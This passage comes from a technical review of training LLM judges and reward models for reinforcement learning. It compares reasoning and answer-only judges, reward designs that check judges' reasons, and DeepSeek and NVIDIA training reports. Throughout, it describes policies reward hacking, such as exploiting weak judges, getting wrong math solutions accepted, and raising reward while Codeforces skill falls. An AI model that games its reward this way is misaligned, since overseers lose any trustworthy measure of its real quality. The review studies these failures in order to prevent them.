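A judge's scattered mistakes on nearly identical stories do little harm, but a consistent preference, such as one for more adjectives, pushes the policy in the same direction at every training step.

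The judge also affects which pairs the policy learns from, and static accuracy doesn't measure this effect. Training loses any pair on which the judge changes its verdict when the stories swap places. If that happens often, the remaining pairs may be unusually easy or have something else in common.

Neither point explains why reasoning judges trained by GRPO alone would do especially badly. Raychev and colleagues hypothesize that rewarding only the verdict teaches the judge reasoning that works on its training pairs but fails on a policy's new outputs. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some support. A policy trained with a judge rewarded only for its verdicts scored 62.0% on creative writing, compared with 69.1% when the judge had also been rewarded for giving the same reasons as human annotators. The policy had started at 41.1%, though, so a judge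 trained by GRPO alone can still be useful.

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) provides similar evidence, though it did not train a policy. Its judges chose the best of eight pieces of creative writing through knockout-style comparisons. A judge trained with a variant of GRPO did 7.6 percentage points worse than one trained by self-distillation. According to the paper, training a separate policy on each judge would be a stronger test.

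### Judge size and policy size

One common view is that a judge should be more capable than the policy it judges. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4B policy and found that its peak rating rose with the size of the answer-only judge, from 1488 with a 4B judge to 1549 with an 8B judge and 1719 with a 14B judge. Size helped less consistently with reasoning judges, where the peak was 1507 with the 8B judge and 1451 with the 14B judge.

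The best way to divide a fixed number of parameters between the policy and the judge also depended on the type of judge. With 12 billion parameters in total, answer-only judging worked better with an 8B policy and a 4B judge than with the sizes reversed (1645 to 1513, averaged over each run's five best ratings). With reasoning judges, the 4B policy and 8B judge did better (1488 to 1402). Runs with the same parameter total did not necessarily use the same amount of compute, since a reasoning judge writes far more text.

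A larger policy may also exploit a judge sooner. Under the 4B reasoning judge, the 4B policy peaked around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130. Gao and colleagues found almost no such effect when they compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, but they measured distance from the starting policy instead of training steps. They also compared only two sizes, so the effect of policy size remains uncertain.

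The problem with all these ratings is that they use another model as the ground truth. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, avoided this by using grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. The judges were ordinary language models with no training as judges. They read a problem and a solution, without seeing the right answer, and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution was correct. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies with GRPO, using the judges' probability of "Yes" as the reward.

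The table shows results for three Qwen2.5 judges. Each judge's acceptance threshold was set so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions at the start. "Later" means steps 101 to 150 for acceptance and step 150 for accuracy.

| Policy | Judge | Wrong solutions accepted, start → later | Policy's accuracy, start → later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | 3B | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
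| 0.5B | 7B | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 56% → 98% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5B | 3B | 36% → 78% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5B | 7B | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |

None of the judges made either policy detectably better at mathematics. The weaker judges made the policies worse, while the 7B judge did no lasting harm. In one solution that the 7B judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41.

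When a program with access to the correct answers supplied the reward instead of the judges, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the judges had been limiting its progress. The smaller policy did not clearly improve even with the correct reward, so a better judge would probably not have helped it in such a short run.

Wang's results also suggest that how fast a policy learns to exploit a judge depends more on the judge's own ability than on how much larger it is than the policy. A 0.5B policy exploited a 3B judge 3.5 times sooner than a 1.5B policy exploited a 7B judge, even though the 3B judge was larger relative to its policy (a ratio of 6.3, compared with 4.9). However, Wang tested only 12 combinations of judge and policy, too few to separate the two explanations formally.

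Parameter count is only a rough guide to that ability. With the same 0.5B policy, a 7B Qwen2.5 judge ended up accepting 47% of wrong solutions, an 8B Llama judge 76% and a 7B OLMo judge 89%.

The gains from a larger judge may also level off. *RANGER* (2026) describes an agent that searches a graph of information and learns from a language model's scores. Replacing a 24B judge with an 8B one lowered the agent's results below an existing baseline, while replacing it with a 128B one improved them only marginally. The 8B judge was also the most lenient. In tests by Xie and colleagues, larger probes trained worse policies.

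### Where the two experiments agree

Reasoning judges did better than answer-only judges in Liu and colleagues' March experiment but worse in Raychev and colleagues' October experiment. The successful March judges were trained to imitate the reference's reasoning before GRPO, while the October judges were trained with GRPO alone. Liu and colleagues also tested reasoning judges trained with GRPO alone, and these did poorly, which agrees with the October result.

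Raychev and colleagues could not copy the March recipe exactly, because their reference produces no reasoning to imitate. They distilled a 4B judge from the reasoning of an ordinary 32B Qwen3 model, but it was much less accurate than the version trained with GRPO. They did not train a policy against the distilled judge.

The experiments also differ in other ways:

| | General-request experiment (March) | Short-story experiment (October) |
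|---|---|---|
| Reference | gpt-oss-120b, reasons before scoring | 32B Qwen3, gives its verdict at once |
| Best judges | Distilled on the reference's reasoning, then GRPO | Answer-only, fine-tuned on the reference's verdicts |
| Judge's output | Mostly a score for each answer | A choice between two stories |
| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
| Model families | Reference from a different family than the judges | All Qwen3 |

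Training length could matter a great deal. The policies that did best with reasoning judges in the March experiment improved sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps, which is longer than the October runs lasted. Three of the four best answer-only policies in the October experiment peaked at step 430 or later, so their decline may not have started. However, steps in the two experiments involve different amounts of data, so they can't be compared directly.

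The scoring format is a less likely explanation. *RRC* argues that generative judges lose much of their value when training turns their comparisons into separate scores, and its ranking-based rewards raised a policy's result on one chat benchmark from 35.8% to 41.3%. The pairwise format might therefore have favoured the October experiment's judges. But when Liu and colleagues switched to pairwise judging, their distilled reasoning judge still did better.

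The winning judges in both experiments may have won because they were the ones most like the reference. In March, the reference reasoned at length, and the winning judges had learned to reproduce that reasoning. In October, the reference and the winning judges were all answer-only Qwen3 models trained by supervised fine-tuning. This explanation is an inference from the two designs, and neither experiment tested it.

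Raychev and colleagues suggest that when a policy starts to produce unfamiliar stories, fine-tuned judges may fall back on the preferences of the models they were built from. An answer-only judge and an answer-only reference might then share preferences, which would lead the reference to overrate the policy. The second judge's nearly even verdicts fit this explanation, but ordinary disagreement about what makes a good story could also produce them.

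Likeness to the reference must mean more than giving the same scores, though. The March experiment's answer-only judge with the reference's criteria had the highest agreement in the first table, but the policies trained against it still ended in reward hacking. If likeness matters, it must be in how a judge scores outputs unlike those in its training data.

### How to settle the disagreement

The test that takes the least compute requires no new training. Raychev and colleagues saved their policies' stories every ten steps, so researchers could have a reasoning model from another family, such as gpt-oss-120b, judge the same stories. If the policies trained on reasoning judges moved ahead, the October ranking would depend largely on the choice of reference. If the answer-only policies kept their lead, similarity to the reference would be a weaker explanation for it.

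A fuller experiment would first train two versions of a reference model on the same human labels, one that answers immediately and one that reasons first. Each version would then provide labels for training three judges from the same base model: an answer-only judge, a reasoning judge trained with GRPO alone, and a reasoning judge distilled before GRPO. The distilled judge for the answer-only reference could learn from the reasoning version's text, but only in cases where the two versions reach the same verdict.

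Every judge would train the same policy with the same algorithm, for long enough to show any late rise or decline. With three repeats, that makes 18 runs. If each run took as long as Liu and colleagues report for a policy trained on a reasoning judge, the total would be up to about 138,000 processor-hours. The answer-only runs would take fewer hours, and using smaller models would also reduce the total.

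If judges did best under the reference that works the way they do, that similarity would explain the conflict. If the distilled judge won under both references, imitating good reasoning would matter more. If the answer-only judge won under both, the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with general requests to see whether story writing is a special case.

People would still have to compare the final policies blind. About 385 independent comparisons between two policies would give a margin of error of five percentage points, compared with about 11 points for the 80 comparisons in the October check. Tasks with known answers could provide a further check that does not depend on any judge's opinion. For example, Xie and colleagues gave their probe-trained policy a difficult multiple-choice science test, and its accuracy rose from 33.5% to 38.8%.

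## What machine-made labels and verdict-only rewards miss

In the October short-story experiment, the smaller judges learned from a reference judge that had learned from Reddit votes. A small judge's accuracy score measured only its agreement with the reference judge.

### Mistakes that a judge inherits

The reference agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, and a 4B judge agreed with the reference 83.2% of the time. If the two models' errors were independent, the 4B judge would agree with the votes at a rate of

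$$0.79 \times 0.832 + 0.21 \times 0.168 \approx 0.69,$$

where the second term covers pairs on which two errors cancel. Depending on how the errors overlap, the real rate could be anywhere from 62% to 96%.

Random label errors do surprisingly little damage to accuracy. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained scalar reward models on data with some "better" and "worse" labels swapped at random. With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. The gap between the scores of better and worse answers shrank faster, halving when about 16% of labels were wrong for a small model and about 33% for a larger one. When half the labels were wrong, and so carried no information, the model still favoured longer answers rather than scoring at random. The correlation between length and score was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels.

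Systematic mistakes are more dangerous than random ones because a judge can learn to treat the pattern as a sign of quality. Later reinforcement learning does not necessarily remove this bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) compares judges that imitated different teachers' reasoning and then went through the same GRPO stage. The final judge's level of bias still depended on its teacher, but judges that imitated a teacher's reasoning were less biased than those that learned only the verdicts.

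### Pairs that are too easy to tell apart

Developers can avoid using a labeller by constructing pairs whose better answer they already know. Whitehouse and colleagues did this for J1, using responses to altered requests and failed mathematics solutions as the worse answers. There is a good case for this approach, because the pairs cost little and the correctness of a mathematics solution doesn't depend on who judges it. *Self-Taught Evaluators* got a higher RewardBench score from constructed pairs than from human labels. J1's 70B judge, trained on 22,000 pairs, also beat DeepSeek-GRM, trained on 237,000 reinforcement-learning examples, on both parts of PPE, although J1 started from a larger model.

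The trouble is that the way a pair was made can give away the answer. Chen and colleagues, the developers of RM-R1, found an extreme case in Skywork's collection of 80,000 preference pairs. In one portion, about 30% of the whole, every rejected answer contained a stray formatting token and no accepted answer did. A judge that looked for this token and guessed on all the other pairs would be right

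$$0.30 \times 1 + 0.70 \times 0.5 = 65\%$$

of the time without assessing a single answer. Deleting the token would not fix the problem, because the accepted answers in that portion were usually single replies and the rejected ones were usually longer conversations.

Deliberately inserted errors can leave subtler traces. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), about a ByteDance model that handles images and text, cites several studies in which reward models trained on pairs of correct and deliberately corrupted answers generalised poorly because they learned to recognise the editing. Seed1.5-VL's developers instead sampled several answers to each question and checked them against a known result, so the right and wrong answers both came unedited from a model.

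Surface features can mislead a judge even when nobody deliberately put them in its training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs in which one answer had an added feature of this kind. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. As a remedy, the paper proposes training on extra machine-made pairs in which the answer with the added feature is labeled as worse.

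### Judges that favour their relatives

A model used as a labeller can also pass on a bias toward its own writing. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges fine-tuned on GPT-4's labels and written feedback ranked GPT-4's answers too high. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the feedback, the researchers kept only examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the same winner. The bias persisted, so at least some of it came from the feedback. A policy trained with such a judge could earn reward by sounding like GPT-4.

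The same problem can affect the final evaluation. *Preference Leakage* (2025) defines leakage for a student model trained on another model's output. It occurs when a judge related to the generator scores the student higher than an equally capable, unrelated judge would. If a developer uses the same model to generate training data and grade the results, the scores may therefore reflect the student's similarity to that model as well as the quality of its answers.

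Testing a judge on held-out labels from its own training source can be just as misleading. Mahan and colleagues' scalar models scored about 94% on held-out pairs from UltraInteract, but the Bradley–Terry model scored below 50% on RewardBench's reasoning questions. An untrained generative judge scored 68.8% on the UltraInteract pairs and 76.6% on the RewardBench questions, so a developer who used only the first test would have picked the wrong model. The two tests also use different prompts, so the labels are probably not the only reason for the reversal.

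### Trained judges and professional writers

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with professional screenwriters, who had marked the better story continuation in each of 500 pairs.

| Judge | Agreement with screenwriters |
|---|---|
| 32B generative judge, imitation then GRPO | 68.3% |
| Same judge after imitation only | 63.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, prompted | 62.0% |
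| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 60.0% |
| 32B scalar reward model | 54.1% |

The margin of error is about four points either way. Gemini and Claude had also supplied labels for training the judge, but the judge agreed with the screenwriters more often than either model did. A judge can therefore outperform the models that label its training data, at least with some help. This judge also learned from over 4,000 pairs that screenwriters had labelled, and the researchers kept a machine-made label only when all the models agreed on it with the pair shown in both orders.

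Whether 68.3% is good depends on how often two screenwriters would agree with each other. A creative-writing test by Wang and colleagues, from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, gives a rough idea. Three annotators assessed each of 350 examples, and the researchers removed those with disagreement, which left 207, or 59%. If the disagreements were about the winner, two of the three annotators still agreed on every removed example, so the agreement rate between any two annotators was

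$$0.591 + \frac{0.409}{3} \approx 0.73.$$

The texts and annotators differ from those in Li and colleagues' study, but the comparison suggests that their judge is not much worse than a person at this kind of task. Human agreement is much higher in mathematics tutoring. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) reports agreement of 0.93 between annotators on 57 shared pairs of tutor responses, so a judge that reached only 68% there would be a poor substitute for a teacher.

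The rate at which people agree with each other is a useful comparison for a judge, but a judge can exceed it. Suppose two people each match a shared standard on 80% of pairs and make independent errors. They will agree with each other on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of pairs, while a judge that always matched the standard would agree with each of them on 80%.

Li and colleagues also asked people to compare the trained policies, which is rare in this field. On 300 new prompts, people preferred stories from a policy trained on the generative judge to those from a policy trained on the scalar model 62.7% of the time, with the rest of the method unchanged. The scalar model had done little better than chance on the screenwriters' pairs, so this is good evidence that a more accurate judge helps, but weaker evidence that the improvement came from written reasoning.

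### What a human label records

Human labels also have faults, as preferences inferred from Reddit votes show. Readers come across each story separately rather than comparing two, and a story posted early or displayed prominently gets more readers. Suppose 1,000 people read one story and 5% vote for it, while 300 read another and 10% vote for it. The first wins by 50 votes to 30, although readers of the second were twice as likely to vote for it. A model that predicts the votes perfectly would reproduce this error.

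Direct ratings can be unstable too. In an example from *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a user asks whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the chatbot replies that it has no strong opinion and that judging character takes careful attention to what someone says and does. This reply received scores of 87 and 54. A rater can reasonably see it as balanced or evasive, and the score depends on which view comes to mind.

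The paper recommends discarding ratings with no preference behind them, where scores for much the same content may swing from 10 to 100. When an answer can reasonably be seen in two ways, it recommends asking the question more carefully. High scores for answers that plainly failed suggest that the rater was confused and call for a better rating form. A label without reasons looks the same in all three cases. If annotators also write down their reasons, developers have some chance of telling the cases apart, and they can check a judge's reasons as well.

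### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A pairwise verdict has only two possible values, so a judge can be right half the time by guessing, whereas a faulty method in mathematics seldom produces the right number. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (January 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how often a right verdict came with a flawed critique on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset in which people explained their choices. The rate was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7B version of RM-R1. It was extremely low for mathematics problems.

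*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user says that a presentation went terribly. One answer offers comfort and some advice for the next day, while the other explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The judge correctly prefers the first answer, but bases its choice on the answer's bullet points. This mistake doesn't lower the judge's accuracy score, but a policy trained on the judge could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

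Lai and colleagues then compared two judges with similar accuracy. RRM-32B, a specialised judge, chose the right answer on 74.7% of HelpSteer3 pairs, and Qwen3-14B, an ordinary model, did so on 74.1%. But RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59.0% of its right verdicts, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. The researchers used each judge to train the same 8B policy. Rewards rose steadily for both policies, but the one trained with Qwen3-14B as judge improved on outside benchmarks, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

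Training that rewards only the verdict often makes the reasons worse. Researchers measured this on HelpSteer3 in four studies, each with its own method:

| Study and measure | Before | After verdict-only training | When training also rewards reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*: human reasons that the judge also gives (higher is better) | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| R-Align, 14B: right verdicts with unsound reasons (lower is better) | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
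| STEP-GRM: correct verdicts on individual criteria (higher is better) | 58.6% | 54.3% | 65.8% |
| RIGHTDIFF: right verdicts with unsound reasons (lower is better) | 10.8% | 22.5% | 4.6% |

In the last three studies, verdict-only training raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.2 points while the reasons got worse. For Lai and colleagues' 8B judge, however, the rate of unsound reasons fell slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%.

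Wang and colleagues also found that many of the judge's bad reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other. Such reasons rose from 17.8% of all the judge's reasons before training to 62.0% after verdict-only training. The judge seems to have picked a winner first and then written praise to support the choice.

Language models did the grading in all these studies, so the exact rates may be inaccurate. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write the reference reasons and check other judges' reasons against them. Gemini 3 Pro also had the lowest rate of unsound reasons on HelpSteer3, at 5.6%, which may be because it judges well, because it was compared with its own reference reasons, or both. Lai and colleagues checked its grading against human annotators, but the method can still penalise a judge for a valid reason that the reference omits.

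### Comparing a judge's reasons with a person's

The most direct remedy is to reward a judge for raising the same points as human critics. Wang and colleagues first tested whether language models could tell if a critique was sound just by reading it. On 49 examples checked by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73.5% of the time and the cheaper GPT-5 mini 49.0%. When the models instead compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique, they were right 91.8% and 85.7% of the time. The improvement is large, though the sample is small.

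The researchers measured the overlap with the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's points that match a human point (precision) with the share of human points that the judge found (recall). Suppose a person made three main points and the judge made four, two of which match. Precision is 1/2, recall is 2/3 and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{2}{3}}{\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{2}{3}} \approx 0.57.$$

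A right verdict earns 1, plus a bonus of up to 1 if the F1 score is above 0.5. A wrong verdict earns 0 whatever its reasons. If the judge had added another irrelevant point, its F1 score would have dropped to exactly 0.5 and it would have lost the bonus. Using recall alone led to reward hacking, probably because recall does not penalise a judge for listing everything it can think of.

R-Align is stricter and gives a reward only if the verdict and the reasons are both right. The difference matters after normalisation. Take a group of eight judgments, of which two are right for good reasons, three are right for poor reasons and three are wrong. With a bonus of 1, the GRPO advantages would be:

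| Reward | Right, good reasons | Right, poor reasons | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Bonus for good reasons | +1.44 | +0.16 | −1.12 |
| Both required | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Under the bonus, a lucky verdict is still slightly encouraged. Under R-Align's rule, training would discourage it as much as a wrong one. (Lai and colleagues actually used PPO, so these figures only illustrate the rule.)

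Few datasets contain human critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained a second model, MetaRM, on HelpSteer3 to predict the combined reward from the question, the two answers and the judge's critique. MetaRM then supplies the bonus for pairs that have only a label. DeepSeek-GRM's vote filter also scores written judgments, but MetaRM's scores are used to train the judge.

MetaRM has to keep learning while the judge does. A version frozen at the start became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed, just as a frozen reward model does when the policy changes. Giving the bonus only to pairs with human critiques worked worse than rewarding verdicts alone. Updating MetaRM throughout training gave about the same results as having human critiques for all the data, but lengthened each training step by 26% for a 7B judge and 17% for a 32B one.

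A reward for a judge model's reasons needs to be tied to its verdict. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, when Wang and colleagues rewarded their judge only for matching human reasons, it produced verdicts that contradicted its own analysis. They therefore multiplied that reward by the reward for a correct verdict.

### Checking one criterion at a time

STEP-GRM, which Chen and colleagues published in November 2026, checks smaller parts of the judgment. The judge writes a list of criteria, picks the better answer or declares a tie on each one, and then names an overall winner. If the judge is already going to pick answer A, it can write "A" beside every criterion.

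To catch this, the researchers trained a separate 4B model, called a probe, to compare two answers on a single criterion. The probe does not see the other criteria or the judge's overall choice, so that choice can't bias its comparison. The judge's reward is 1 for the right overall verdict, plus up to 1 for the share of criteria on which it agrees with the probe, and up to 0.2 for correct formatting. If the judge picks answer A on five criteria and the probe agrees on three, a right verdict with correct formatting earns 1.8 (1 + 0.6 + 0.2).

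These rewards are added together, so a wrong verdict whose criteria all match the probe's receives the same reward, 1.2, as a right verdict with no matches. Nothing in the formula requires the overall verdict to follow from the criteria.

STEP-GRM also teaches the judge which criteria to write. After the judge has written an assessment, the same model rereads it with a set of reference criteria in view. For each token, let $\Delta_t$ be the increase in log-probability that results from seeing the reference. The token gets the weight

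$$g_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5\Delta_t}},$$

and training reinforces tokens with high weights most. A token with $\Delta_t = 0.5$ gets a weight of 0.92, and one with $\Delta_t = -0.5$ gets 0.08. The judge thereby learns to favour what it would have written with the reference in front of it, and doesn't need the reference later.

The probe and the reference criteria improve different things. Without the probe, accuracy on individual criteria fell from 65.8% to 56.5%. Without the reference criteria, the overlap between the judge's criteria and those in human feedback fell from 35.3% to 28.8%. Training the probe mattered more than its size, since replacing the trained 4B probe with an untrained 32B model gave worse results.

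The probe's labels are still machine-made. The probe was trained on evaluations by a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, and the researchers kept only the evaluations whose overall verdict matched the dataset's label. That filter checked only the verdict, so some of the evaluations may have reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons.

### Rewarding the differences that matter

In RIGHTDIFF, also from November, Chen and colleagues have the judge list the differences between the two answers and mark each as material or immaterial. A factual error is material, while extra length or decorative formatting is not unless the user asked about it. The judge turns the material differences into criteria, compares the answers on each and picks a winner.

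A large model wrote the examples from which the judge first learned this procedure. It never saw the label while writing. When it wrote the criteria, it saw only the list of differences and not the answers, which made it harder to invent a criterion to suit an answer it preferred. The material differences and criteria from examples with the right verdict then became the reference evidence for GRPO.

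When the judge's verdict is right, its reward is the sum of its claims' match scores divided by $K$, the number of pieces of reference evidence. When the verdict is wrong, the reward is zero. Each claim can match only one piece of evidence. Suppose the reference has four pieces and the judge makes six claims. Only the first four claims count, so if their match scores are 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the reward for a right verdict is $2/4 = 0.5$.

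Both restrictions make the reward harder to exploit. Without the limit on claims, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3. Without one-to-one matching, a vague claim could count several times, and the RM-Bench score fell from 76.1% to 74.5%. Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them gave a score of 74.0%, which is a reason for caution about STEP-GRM's design.

Verdict-only training raised this judge's RewardBench score from 84.2% to 85.4% but lowered its RM-Bench score from 73.5% to 71.8%. RM-Bench deliberately varies style, so a judge that had learned to rely on style would be expected to lose points there.

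*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) applies a related check to mathematical proofs. A verifier can be right to reject a proof but cite a fault that doesn't exist, so a second check tests whether the stated faults are real. This greatly reduced the number of invented faults. The developers could then label new, harder proofs automatically by using more computation for verification, which is perhaps the best argument for machine-made labels in a field where people struggle to keep up.

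### Whether better reasons make a better reward

Each of these methods has a verdict-only version for comparison, but only some of the researchers used that version to train a policy.

| Method | Judge | Gain over verdict-only training, in points | Policy compared with one trained on the verdict-only judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRM | 7B | 1.9 on average over seven tests | Preferred 52% to 39% |
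| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | 30B | RM-Bench 2.2, JudgeBench 6.3 | Ahead in creative writing |
| R-Align | 14B | RewardBench 2 3.9, HelpSteer3 0.8, PPE Preference 0 | 61.7 to 59.4 on average over eight tests |
| STEP-GRM | 4B | RewardBench 1.8, RM-Bench 0.8 | Not compared |
| RIGHTDIFF | 8B | RewardBench 0.7, RM-Bench 4.3 | Not compared |

The MetaRM paper reports an average of 64.8% for its 7B judge, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%, compared with 61.6% for the verdict-only version. Gains of a point or less in the table could easily be due to chance.

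Wang and colleagues trained two 7B policies for 100 steps of GRPO, one on each judge, and had four language models compare the answers. All four preferred the policy trained with MetaRM's help, but the margins varied widely, from 24 points (58% to 34%) with Gemini 3 Pro to 5 points (49% to 44%) with a Qwen model. In a separate comparison, each judge chose among eight solutions to programming problems, and tests rather than a model's opinion determined whether the chosen solution was correct. The MetaRM judge's choices passed 86.0% of the time and the verdict-only judge's 75.0%. Without any selection, the model that wrote the solutions passed 77.1% of the time, so using the verdict-only judge was slightly worse than using no judge.

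In Lai and colleagues' experiment, verdict-only training hardly improved the judge as a source of reward. With 14B judges, the policy trained on the untrained judge averaged 59.1 and the one trained on the verdict-only judge averaged 59.4. With 8B judges, the averages were 58.1 and 57.6. R-Align's policies did better, averaging 61.7 with the 14B judge and 59.7 with the 8B judge. But on four mathematics, science and coding tests with known answers, the better R-Align policy averaged 63.4, slightly below the starting policy's 64.2, while the policy trained on the 14B verdict-only judge fell to 61.9. R-Align's improvement over the starting policy came from open-ended tasks such as those in Arena-Hard, so flaws that the graders of those tasks overlook could have inflated it.

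Lai and colleagues also report that the share of a judge's verdicts that were both correct and well reasoned had a correlation of 0.95 on HelpSteer3 with the results of the policy trained with that judge, compared with 0.37 for accuracy. The comparison seems to cover only seven judges, whose accuracy ranged from 72.9% to 76.3%, which is too narrow a range for accuracy to predict much. RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed, also had the lowest rate of well-reasoned verdicts, so that one judge may account for much of the 0.95 correlation.

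The 7B policies trained by DPO with the STEP-GRM and RIGHTDIFF 8B judges scored 56.6% and 56.4% on Arena-Hard, while a policy trained with a Skywork scalar model scored 55.1%. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained with the verdict-only judge, so nobody can tell how much of this small lead came from better reasons. These methods are also supposed to reduce the danger that a policy will find a judge's weaknesses, but DPO on a fixed set of answers gives a policy little opportunity to find them.

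## What developers report about judges in their own training

Most of the experiments that trained policies against generative judges used policies with 8 billion parameters or fewer. DeepSeek and NVIDIA build much larger models, and their technical reports describe their judges in enough detail to show how their practice changed. In early 2025, DeepSeek kept learned rewards out of most of its reinforcement learning. By 2026, both companies were training generative judges with reinforcement learning and using them to reward policies.

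### DeepSeek-R1

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO and used programs to compute the reward for mathematics, coding and logic tasks. It did not use a learned reward model for these tasks because it had observed that policies tend to exploit such models in large training runs, and because retraining the reward model would have taken a lot more computation.

DeepSeek used a generative judge to prepare training data, but not to supply the reward. It prompted its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare pairs of answers for helpfulness. V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs whose average scores differed by more than one point. It also kept the better and worse answers similar in length overall. DeepSeek then trained a scalar reward model on the remaining 66,000 pairs. It also had V3 check some answers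 against known solutions when choosing examples for supervised fine-tuning.

These precautions did not prevent reward hacking. DeepSeek shows a run in which the reward kept rising while the policy got worse at Codeforces programming problems. This is stronger evidence than a disagreement between two judges, because tests determine whether a program works. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning.

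DeepSeek trained V3's reward model on data that included "the chain-of-thought leading to the reward", according to the DeepSeek-V3 report, as quoted in *From reward to reason* (Sashank, 2025). DeepSeek thought this helped to limit reward hacking on specific tasks.

### NVIDIA's Nemotron judges

NVIDIA kept revising the judge for its Nemotron 3 models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a precaution against long-winded answers. In each group of answers to the same prompt, the one with the shortest reasoning gets a bonus of 0.5, and so does the one with the shortest final answer. An answer gets a bonus only if its original reward is high enough, so the policy isn't rewarded for short, poor answers. Comparing answers only within a group avoids penalising questions that need long answers. Outputs became 30% less verbose during training, with no loss of accuracy.

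For the next model, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA built the judge from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model and trained it on human preferences. The judge can follow criteria supplied by developers, and NVIDIA used this to guide Super's responses about safety and its own identity. The judge supplied rewards alongside programmatic checks throughout the main stage of reinforcement learning, and again in a separate final stage. DeepSeek had used its preference rewards much less.

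NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited the reward model, especially a smaller or weaker one. Reasoning judges helped, but "substantial failure cases still remain". NVIDIA responded by adding training data and building a larger judge from an early version of Ultra. The new judge reads two answers, scores each one and ranks them. If it has several criteria, it scores and ranks the answers on each criterion before giving overall scores, and only the overall scores count toward the policy's reward. After each round of training, NVIDIA looked for weaknesses on its internal chat benchmarks and collected data to address them. It could also give the judge new criteria without retraining it.

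*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA penalised long reasoning when training the judge, which helped make policy training substantially faster. In the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, training with judges that had learned to reason at greater length produced better policies, so the faster judge may also be easier to exploit.

NVIDIA's second change was to have the judge compare each of the policy's answers with one written by Gemma 4, an open Google model. Previously, the judge compared the policy's answers with one another in a cycle. If each of 16 answers is compared only with the next one, the judge makes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed for every pair, but how good an answer looks depends on the quality of the next one. The new method also takes 16 comparisons, and it compares every answer with the same one. It may become less informative once the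 policy's answers are nearly always better than Gemma's.

Finally, NVIDIA replaced the judge's overall score with the average of its scores on the individual criteria. Every criterion now counts toward the overall score, but the average gives minor criteria the same weight as major ones.

The table summarises these arrangements, together with that of DeepSeek-V4, whose policy acts as its own judge.

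| Model | Judge's task | Judge's training | What the judge scores | Other rewards | Reported failure or precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Labelling pairs for a scalar model; checking training examples | Prompted only | Pairs; single answers against a known solution | Programs for mathematics, code and logic | Reward hacking; preference rewards in only 400 steps |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Chat, including identity and safety | Reinforcement learning on human preferences | Pairs | Programs, including software tests | Criteria for sensitive topics |
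| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Chat | Reinforcement learning | Pairs | Programs for code, format and tool use | Growing exploitation; larger judge |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Tasks that are hard to verify | Reinforcement learning, jointly with the policy | Single or paired scoring not specified | Rules and tests for easily verified tasks | Scoring guided by criteria |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Chat | Reinforcement learning with a length penalty | Each answer against a fixed one | Rewards for abstaining when unsure | Same opponent for every answer; averaged criteria |

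DeepSeek used GRPO to train V4's specialist models, so it presumably also used GRPO to train their judging. NVIDIA describes its judge training only as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Some researchers still use an existing model as a judge without further training. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b this way to supply the reward in a GRPO run, so that its method would also work on tasks without checkable answers.

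### Combining judges with programs

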